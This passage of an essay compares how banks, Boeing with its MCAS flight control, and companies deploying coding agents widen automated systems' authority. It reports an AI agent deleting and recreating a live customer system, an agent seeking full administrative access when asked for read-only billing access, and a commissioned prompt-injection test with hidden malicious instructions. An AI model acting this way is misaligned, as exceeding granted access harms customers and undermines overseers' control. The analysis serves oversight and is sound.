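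Another gap is that an index of the whole bank would hardly have revealed the weak risk control inside one JPMorgan office. The bank had come through the crisis well and prided itself on having the best risk management in the industry. According to the task force, the office's risk committee rarely met, and its regular attendees all came from the office itself. A company with a respected head of AI safety could have the same problem in a department that person seldom visits.

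After the losses, the bank changed several things the index measures. JPMorgan Chase reported that the board's risk committee would have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and would have a say in that person's pay. The committee would also get regular reports on model approvals and on breaches of major limits. The first change seems the most valuable to me, because a chief executive who can fire the risk officer without the committee's agreement can usually prevail in a disagreement without having to justify their position.

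The board also cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million, in a year of record profits. The bank replaced the managers responsible and took back as much of their earlier pay as its rules allowed. These penalties may make executives more careful, but they depend on the loss becoming public. They do little to help a reviewer in January, before the model has led to any losses, when the business wants an answer by the end of the month.

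### How far this applies to AI permissions

These economists measured breaches of reported VaR, estimates of default, actual defaults and losses in share prices, and inferred from them how incentives had affected the banks' decisions. They didn't observe any approvals, so they couldn't see who changed a number or whether a reviewer objected. Their research supports the claim that people with something to gain from a low estimate tend to produce one, but it doesn't show that moving the final decision to a particular person would fix this.

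The incentive is also unusually clear in banking. A lower risk estimate reduces required capital by a known formula, so a bank has a reason to adjust its model even by a few percent. A manager who wants an AI agent to act without supervision may save staff time or meet a target, but rarely gains anything so precise. The effect could therefore be smaller for AI agents, but it could also be larger because the manager's figures face fewer checks. A bank can compare a VaR model's daily prediction with the next day's trading results, while a team that claims its agent is safe enough to pay suppliers often hasn't made a prediction specific enough to test.

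Companies could fix this part fairly cheaply. Whoever proposes expanding an agent's authority can write down the error rate they expect before the change takes effect. Someone outside the team then counts the mistakes in a random sample of the agent's actions. If a manager predicts that 0.5% of payments will be wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about five errors. Fifteen would be very unlikely if the prediction were right, and would be a good reason to restore the old limit and trust the manager's next estimate less.

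A company could also borrow the design of the syndicated-loan study. It would give the same agent and test records to two groups, only one of which benefits from the launch, and ask each to estimate how often the agent will fail. One pair of estimates wouldn't prove much, since informed people often disagree. But if the group that benefits gave the lower estimate in 18 of 20 cases, the company would have direct evidence of bias in its own approvals, which the bank studies can't provide.

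## Boeing's MCAS: widening the authority of an automated flight control

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI. It could push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX without the pilots commanding it. Its history matters for AI because Boeing greatly expanded its authority a year before American regulators certified the aircraft, and documents show who approved the change and what they didn't know.

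On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots couldn't recover.

Much of the evidence comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and dates in it are harder to dispute than its conclusions about motives.

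### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The engines didn't fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

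The problem appeared in a high-speed test turn. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then chose MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

MCAS could originally act only at high speed and above a certain g-force and angle of attack, conditions that airline flights rarely meet. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised that limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

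The larger movement was also more dangerous because MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without a response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move. Two activations could move the stabilizer by 5 degrees, which would have taken more than eight activations at the original limit.

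Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing therefore knew how to build these safeguards before it left them out of the 737 MAX.

### Who approved the larger limit

On 30 March 2016 Boeing engineers presented the redesign to the senior leaders of the 737 MAX programme. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it. The presentation was about improving the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and two days later a manager described the MCAS update in an email as addressing "a special case". Leaders who hear a change described this way are more likely to ask whether it fixes the handling than what the software could do to the aircraft if it acted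 by mistake.

Teal later told the House Transportation Committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also hadn't known that one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly to it in a simulator. Teal was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported directly to him. Boeing had awarded him stock after the aircraft's first flight in January 2016, partly for keeping the programme on schedule.

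Engineers below Teal asked the right questions. In December 2015, one engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept counteracting attempts to adjust the stabilizer at low speed, and the same engineer recommended looking into it. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

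Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that the test pilot's problem involved "no real requirement violation". Boeing made a minor adjustment and planned no extra flight tests. The group also saw no need to redesign MCAS to handle faulty sensor readings. Boeing told the committee that technical experts and pilots had used their collective expertise to reach this judgment, because they thought crews could manage the situation with familiar procedures. They recorded their reasoning in an email, where a reviewer who read only the formal certification documents wouldn't have found it.

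### A hazard rating based on fast pilots

Boeing's view of the danger depended on how quickly pilots would react. In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses for failures expected to kill several people. The engineer who reported the tests asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow.

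Boeing assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In its hazard assessment, the company didn't rate such an activation as serious enough to require a second sensor.

Boeing recorded the design and the test results in an internal document called a coordination sheet. The July 2015 version gives the limit as 0.6 degrees and includes both reaction times. The version dated 30 March 2016, the day of the approval, gives the limit as 2.5 degrees and leaves the account of the reaction tests almost unchanged. Those tests had covered only the high-speed turn, although MCAS could now act at low speed too. Boeing also failed to update the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the low-speed expansion, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes.

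Repeating the assessment might not have been enough, because Boeing's engineers could have reached the same rating if they had again assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all the alarms that a failed sensor can set off at once. The board examined the two fatal flights and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS had also misfired, and none of the three crews had reacted as Boeing assumed. The review panel found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Boeing needed new evidence about how pilots react, as well as a new calculation for the larger movement.

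### What the FAA was told

Different parts of the FAA knew different things:

- The office that decided on pilot training didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.
- The office that oversaw Boeing had delegated the MCAS approvals to the company. Boeing didn't update the relevant certification plans, and the staff who needed to know also learned of the redesign only after the crash.
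- The FAA's test pilots in Seattle knew, because the redesign affected tests they took part in, but they didn't tell the other offices.

About three hours after the leadership meeting on 30 March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training office for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the original design better than the new one. The FAA official who agreed to the removal didn't know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

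Three years earlier, Boeing employees had agreed to tell people outside the company that MCAS was an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Technically, MCAS was part of that system. But the description made it seem less important, and none of the 88 papers on particular certification issues for the 737 MAX dealt specifically with MCAS.

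Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, described it as new, and disclosed that its range had expanded to low speeds. It also points out that FAA staff watched the expanded version in flight tests. The test pilots' knowledge supports part of this defence. The review panel said that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that disconnected groups had received the information in fragments.

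The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". If both findings are right, a company could follow the process without key officials knowing that a flight control's limit had quadrupled.

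### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Boeing's own staff gave many of the approvals on the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work, and since 2005 it has done so through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives, employees who checked on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the rules. The FAA office overseeing them had 24 engineers.

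The FAA has good reasons to delegate, since it doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries delegate too. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights, so delegation is compatible with a very good safety record. The FAA was supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical work for itself.

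While Boeing was expanding MCAS's authority on the 737 MAX, the FAA was giving Boeing more authority to approve the system. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In 2015 it had decided to keep the approval of a stabilizer safety analysis that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval. A month later it rejected a second analysis related to MCAS because the analysis needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

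Boeing paid the representatives, supervised them and, under the ODA programme, appointed them. Under the older system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with an FAA contact. The new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that fewer questions would reach the FAA. One engineer who had worked under both systems said that the engineers the FAA appointed knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

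The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was also an authorized representative, but representatives had no specific duty to report such concerns to the FAA, and this concern stayed within Boeing. At least four representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets with the ten-second result. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about it, and Boeing couldn't find a record of sharing the sheets with the agency.

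### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. The FAA has five levels of training for such a switch, from A to E, and Boeing aimed for no more than Level B, which a pilot can complete on a computer. In May 2013 Teal listed this goal among the programme's open risks and named an autopilot change caused by MCAS as one concern.

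Cost also gave Boeing employees a reason to keep describing MCAS as minor when its authority grew. A Boeing record from the same month begins with "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", mentions changes to manuals and training, and recommends looking into dropping the name MCAS. An authorized representative agreed to the plan to describe the software as an addition to speed trim. This doesn't prove that anyone thought MCAS was dangerous and concealed it. The employees may have sincerely believed that pilots didn't need to know about it.

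The FAA's managers were under pressure as well. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove copper foil that protected the wings of another aircraft, the 787, from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overrode their experts a week later. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official suspected it had done so deliberately to make a refusal look too expensive. The managers were entitled to disagree with their experts, but they had to decide after Boeing had already run up most of the cost of a refusal.

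### The 2016 survey of undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit. More than 520 took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the respondents, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. Another question found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In comments, respondents cited high workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving as both a company expert and an FAA representative.

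The committee's report sometimes says the 39% "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. The survey also covered the whole ODA unit and had no questions specifically about MCAS. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or they may have been too afraid to respond. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people. If the unit already had around 1,500 members, at least 13% of them had perceived pressure, even if nobody who skipped the survey had.

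When the committee asked about the 39% in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. He acknowledged that Boeing faced competitive pressure but said it never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft described regular training for managers, and audits that the FAA had checked. But knowing how to report pressure is of limited use to the 29% who feared the consequences of reporting it.

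### The 2020 law and the years after it

The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with the representatives' work for the FAA, and requires the FAA to approve new representatives. It also required the outside review that the FAA published as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

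The FAA could already punish interference before the law passed. In August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in penalties for violations that included undue pressure on representatives at a 787 factory (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). That is a small sum for Boeing, but a formal finding may still embarrass the managers involved.

Early evidence after the law passed was discouraging. The FAA interviewed Boeing employees from May to July 2021, and 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviacionaldia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021)). The FAA wrote to Boeing that its culture "appears to hamper" open communication between the representatives and the regulator. But it was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed or how representative they were (HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny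 by FAA*). Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it was continuously working to ensure the representatives' independence.

In a later survey that Boeing commissioned, 24.1% of the people who were supposed to speak up for the regulator had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. That was an improvement on 2019. It was also lower than the 29% in 2016, but the questions may have differed too much to compare.

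In April 2024 SPEEA (2024), a union that represents Boeing engineers, alleged that managers had retaliated against two representatives. According to the union, the engineers had insisted that Boeing re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. The union was in a legal dispute with Boeing over a report on the case, so its account gives only one side. If it is accurate, the two were punished for asking Boeing to look again at an old approval after something had changed, the kind of request that might have exposed the problem with MCAS.

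The FAA's independence also came into question when it tested the repaired aircraft. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about reaction time had proved wrong, and Boeing, which had the most to gain from a good result, was again affecting how the FAA tested it.

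### Pilots could switch it off

The pilots could take away MCAS's authority with two switches in the flight deck that cut electrical power to the stabilizer motor. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired in the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot riding along told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry listed several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next day's crew didn't know what had worked.

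Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from the manual. Boeing had also considered a light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. The light would at least have told pilots about the system, but Boeing decided against it. Boeing argued that pilots only had to recognise a stabilizer moving by itself, whatever the cause. A pilot who hears several alarms may not recognise this in time, and the larger stabilizer movement left less time to respond.

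The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but let it keep flying. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and was the last aviation authority to do so. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

### An approval carried over to a larger authority

Boeing's leaders knowingly approved the redesign, but the people responsible for several earlier decisions didn't properly reconsider them. Those decisions had depended on MCAS's smaller original authority, and they were easier to defend when it could move the stabilizer only slightly, in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had decided that pilots would react in time and that one sensor was enough. The FAA had accepted MCAS as a minor addition to speed trim, and its training office relied on an outdated description when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

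Banks have a similar problem when they extend a model beyond its original purpose, but the new use is often visible. MCAS kept its name, its purpose and most of its documentation, so someone who had read about it in 2015 had no obvious reason to read about it again in 2016.

An organization could guard against this by recording which other decisions depend on a system's current limit. Suppose the retailer wants to raise its refund agent's limit from $50 to $500. Finance may have agreed to check only a small sample of payments because each was at most $50. The fraud team may have decided not to monitor the agent for the same reason, and an engineer may have let it rely on a single database to confirm that a customer returned the goods. All three would have to confirm or change their decisions before the new limit took effect.

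This slows expansions, and for a rise from $50 to $55 it would probably be a waste of time. A written procedure also isn't enough to enforce it. Teal told the committee that Boeing would have had to update its certification plans when MCAS changed, but Boeing didn't, and the aircraft flew anyway. The retailer's software could keep the old limit until finance, the fraud team and the engineer have all replied.

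## Coding agents at Amazon and the setting of workplace agents' permissions

Boeing had to redesign MCAS to give it a larger limit, and two executives approved the redesign. An AI agent in an office can gain authority much more easily. It often works through the account of the employee who starts it and can do whatever that account allows, even if nobody considered what the agent itself should be able to do. This reportedly happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, though Amazon disputes much of the press coverage.

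### The December interruption at AWS

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 for its own engineers and for paying customers. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people told the Financial Times that the system was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

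The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees described another recent incident involving Q Developer, a different Amazon tool. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

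*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, from Last Week in AWS, describes two Amazon rebuttals. In the first, published on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It stressed that the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon.

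The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and the Financial Times's sources agree that the engineers had too much access. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the system by hand, but most would have hesitated before deleting something customers were using. AWS could have prevented the interruption by giving the engineer less access, or by giving the agent less access than the engineer, but Amazon's explanation deals only with the engineer's access.

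### Whose permissions the agent used

AWS told The Stack that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. So either someone approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or someone had already changed the settings so that it wouldn't ask. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests the second, but Amazon hasn't said which happened.

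The engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected", AWS added. A role is a named bundle of permissions that a person or a program can take on. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports identify who had granted this one, and there are several possibilities:

- An administrator may have made the role too broad by mistake. "Misconfigured", Amazon's own word, fits this best.
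- The engineer may have held a broad role for good reason, such as emergency repairs, and started Kiro while using it.
- Colleagues may have added permissions to the role one at a time over the years, with nobody removing any.

A company would check new roles in the first case, keep agents out of emergency roles in the second, and cut back old permissions in the third. In all three, whoever approved the role was probably thinking of what a person would do with it, and whoever started Kiro was thinking of the task. Quite possibly, nobody decided that an agent should be able to delete a live system unattended.

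Agents can also try to get more access than people meant them to have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. An employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. A busy employee who saw only a request to "set up billing access" might have approved it.

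After the December event, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers depend on. The Stack points out that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. It's also unclear what the peer reviews. A colleague reviewing every change would have had a chance to see that Kiro was about to delete the environment. But if the peer only reviews whether an engineer should have access, an agent could use that access months later without anyone checking. A peer is also likely to share the engineer's manager and deadlines.

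### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. The worst lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). AWS wasn't involved in any of the incidents.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report about internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times, partly because of Q, and the incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process.

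The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC saw internal documents with the same wording. The Financial Times also obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the retail site's technology. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as already in force.

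Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its second rebuttal, on 11 March, Amazon denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

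Business Insider reported a different restriction, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review any change to these systems, and had to use an internal tool to document and approve it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". As reported, the two-reviewer rule applies whether or not AI helped write the change. Amazon could therefore have introduced the rule and still truthfully denied new requirements for engineers who use AI. The reported senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Treadwell's email described a plan that Amazon later narrowed.

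Senior sign-off might have helped prevent the 2 March outage, if that was the incident with the wiki, because a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date. The AI tool in that incident had no authority to change anything and only gave advice, which a person trusted too much. On 5 March Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders, and the change reportedly skipped an existing approval process. If so, adding more approvers would not have stopped it. Amazon needed software to block the installation of unapproved changes, much as Citigroup needed software to block unapproved increases in a trading limit.

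### Pressure to use the tools

Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use AI heavily at the time. In an internal memo in November 2025, a few weeks before the AWS interruption, Amazon steered engineers towards Kiro and said it didn't plan to support additional third-party coding tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI tools every week and closely tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and the Miami Herald.

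Some employees responded by faking their use of AI. In *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026), Roytburg recounts a Financial Times report that staff ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that the numbers wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several thought their managers watched the numbers anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Another employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

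Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May, saying it had achieved its purpose, and Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In a memo to engineers published in October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm. But Terkowitz also found that they correlate well with results that matter, and urged engineers who hadn't taken up AI to do so as soon as possible.

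None of this shows that a target caused the December interruption. The 80% goal was about using AI, and an engineer could meet it while checking every action. But approving each command takes time, so an engineer who has to do it will find the tool less useful and probably use it less. A usage target therefore gives engineers a reason to allow the agent more freedom, even though it doesn't cover permissions. The measure that replaced the leaderboard counts AI-assisted code that goes live. It is harder to inflate with trivial tasks, but it also gives engineers a reason to want quick approval.

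Amazon also has an unusual stake in the outcome because it sells Kiro. A manager who restricted the agent inside Amazon would be limiting a product that the company was asking customers to trust.

### When the vendor changes the default

Most companies rent their agents from a vendor, and the vendor's default settings determine what the agent may do until someone at the company changes them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it wrote to a file or ran a command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative". On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI system called a classifier checks each action, and actions it classifies as safe go ahead without a person's approval. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks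 the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval of every action.

If an administrator had already set a default for the company, nothing changed. Otherwise, the agent's authority expanded without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Anthropic gave its large Enterprise customers more time and promised to email their administrators before switching them over. Those administrators can refuse, but if they overlook the email, their companies will get the new default too.

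Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people weren't really checking the agent's requests. Users approved 97% of them. To find out how many dangerous requests people would catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

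The overlap is also informative. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. A company that used both checks would have stopped

937 + 6 = 943

of the 1,053 commands, barely more than with the classifier alone. In this test, at least, keeping the human approval as a second safeguard would have added very little.

Auto mode also lets an agent run for longer and do more, so it could lead to more mistakes in total even if the rate of mistakes is lower. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier's 116. If both rates held in real work and the share of dangerous commands stayed the same, an agent in auto mode could run nearly eight times as many commands before more dangerous ones got through than under the testers' review.

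The rates may well not hold outside the study, because the testers worked in an environment built for it, where a wrong approval couldn't destroy anything of theirs. An engineer about to change a live payment system would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and the longer its agents run, the more usage it can sell. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, the kind of changes AWS's engineers were making in December.

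Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even fresh testers missed most of them. The type of request may matter more. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of requests about single actions. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. A company that wants real human approval could therefore ask for it less often and at more important points.

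Two vendors can also offer modes that sound alike but protect customers to different degrees. Anthropic paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack Anthropic's agents in auto mode and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in "Auto-review" mode, using malicious instructions hidden in material the agents were reading. None of the 720 attempts against each Anthropic model succeeded, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't a reliable ranking, because Anthropic commissioned it and OpenAI has since released a newer version. But an administrator who approved "automatic review" for one product would need separate evidence before approving it for the other.

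### How users expand an agent's authority

Users had been loosening Claude Code's permissions long before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, also allows one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, so the new default reduced the agent's authority for some users.

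Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' manual approval of agents' actions changes with experience. It drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The figures on experience cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to personal notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

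These notes also record that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. This suggests that many of them were still paying attention but had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In effect, they had exchanged an approval right for a veto, which works only while the user is watching. Watching is easy during a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but harder during the very longest turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

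Anthropic attributes the rise to gradually growing trust, but notes that the default at the time required approval for each action, so some users may have been changing the product to suit themselves. The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day, weekends included, and someone using it that much might have wanted fewer interruptions from the first week. The study also covers how people used one vendor's products, not what their employers had agreed to, so it can't show how many of those who turned off approval had a manager who knew.

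That last gap matters most for a company. A user who clicks "don't ask again" saves a few seconds each time, while the company bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a customer database. The user may still be the best judge of whether the agent can safely run a test on their own laptop, but their habits shouldn't determine what the agent may do to systems that other people depend on.

### Administrators' limits

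Administrators can take some of these decisions away from users. In Claude Code, they can fix the starting mode for everyone, turn auto mode off, or list actions that the classifier must block even if a user asks for them.

An administrator can also expand an agent's authority for a whole company at once. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because its engineers had grown so tired of approving requests that they were bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode probably restricted those engineers, since about 10% of sessions now include at least one blocked action. An administrator considering such a change therefore needs to know how people use the agent, as well as what the written policy permits.

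On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service now in preview that sets a stricter kind of limit. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents can't break them. The proof is meant to cover every situation, not only the ones somebody thought to test. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains that AWS wants to free companies from having a person review each critical decision.

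But a proof that an agent complies with a rule is only as useful as the rule. If AWS's rule in December had required Kiro to stay within the engineer's role, deleting the environment would apparently have complied with it. As these tools improve, whoever writes the rules increasingly decides an agent's authority. In many companies that is likely to be an engineer or an IT administrator, who may know very little about the agent's work.

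### A separate identity and a named sponsor

Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. An organization can instead give each agent its own identity, with separate permissions and log entries. An administrator can then let an engineer delete a live system but forbid the engineer's agent from doing so. When something goes wrong, the administrator can also check the logs to see whether the engineer or the agent did it.

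Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, its system for managing agents' identities, distinguishes an agent's owner from its sponsor. The owner handles technical administration, while the sponsor, a person or group on the business side, is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it still needs its access. If the sponsor leaves the company, the role can pass to their manager so the agent doesn't keep running with nobody responsible for it.

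If the sponsor's decisions are binding, this solves the problem of the support supervisor who has to explain an agent's mistakes but can't change its limits. But the sponsor isn't an independent reviewer. The natural sponsor of a refund agent, for example, is the support manager, who gains most from a higher limit. A sponsor is therefore a good person to propose an expansion and to request renewal when access expires, but someone else should approve any access that could hurt another department.

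A company could also let the sponsor reduce the agent's authority at any time without asking anyone. The sponsor usually hears about problems first and has little reason to cut back a useful agent unless something is wrong.

### Official advice

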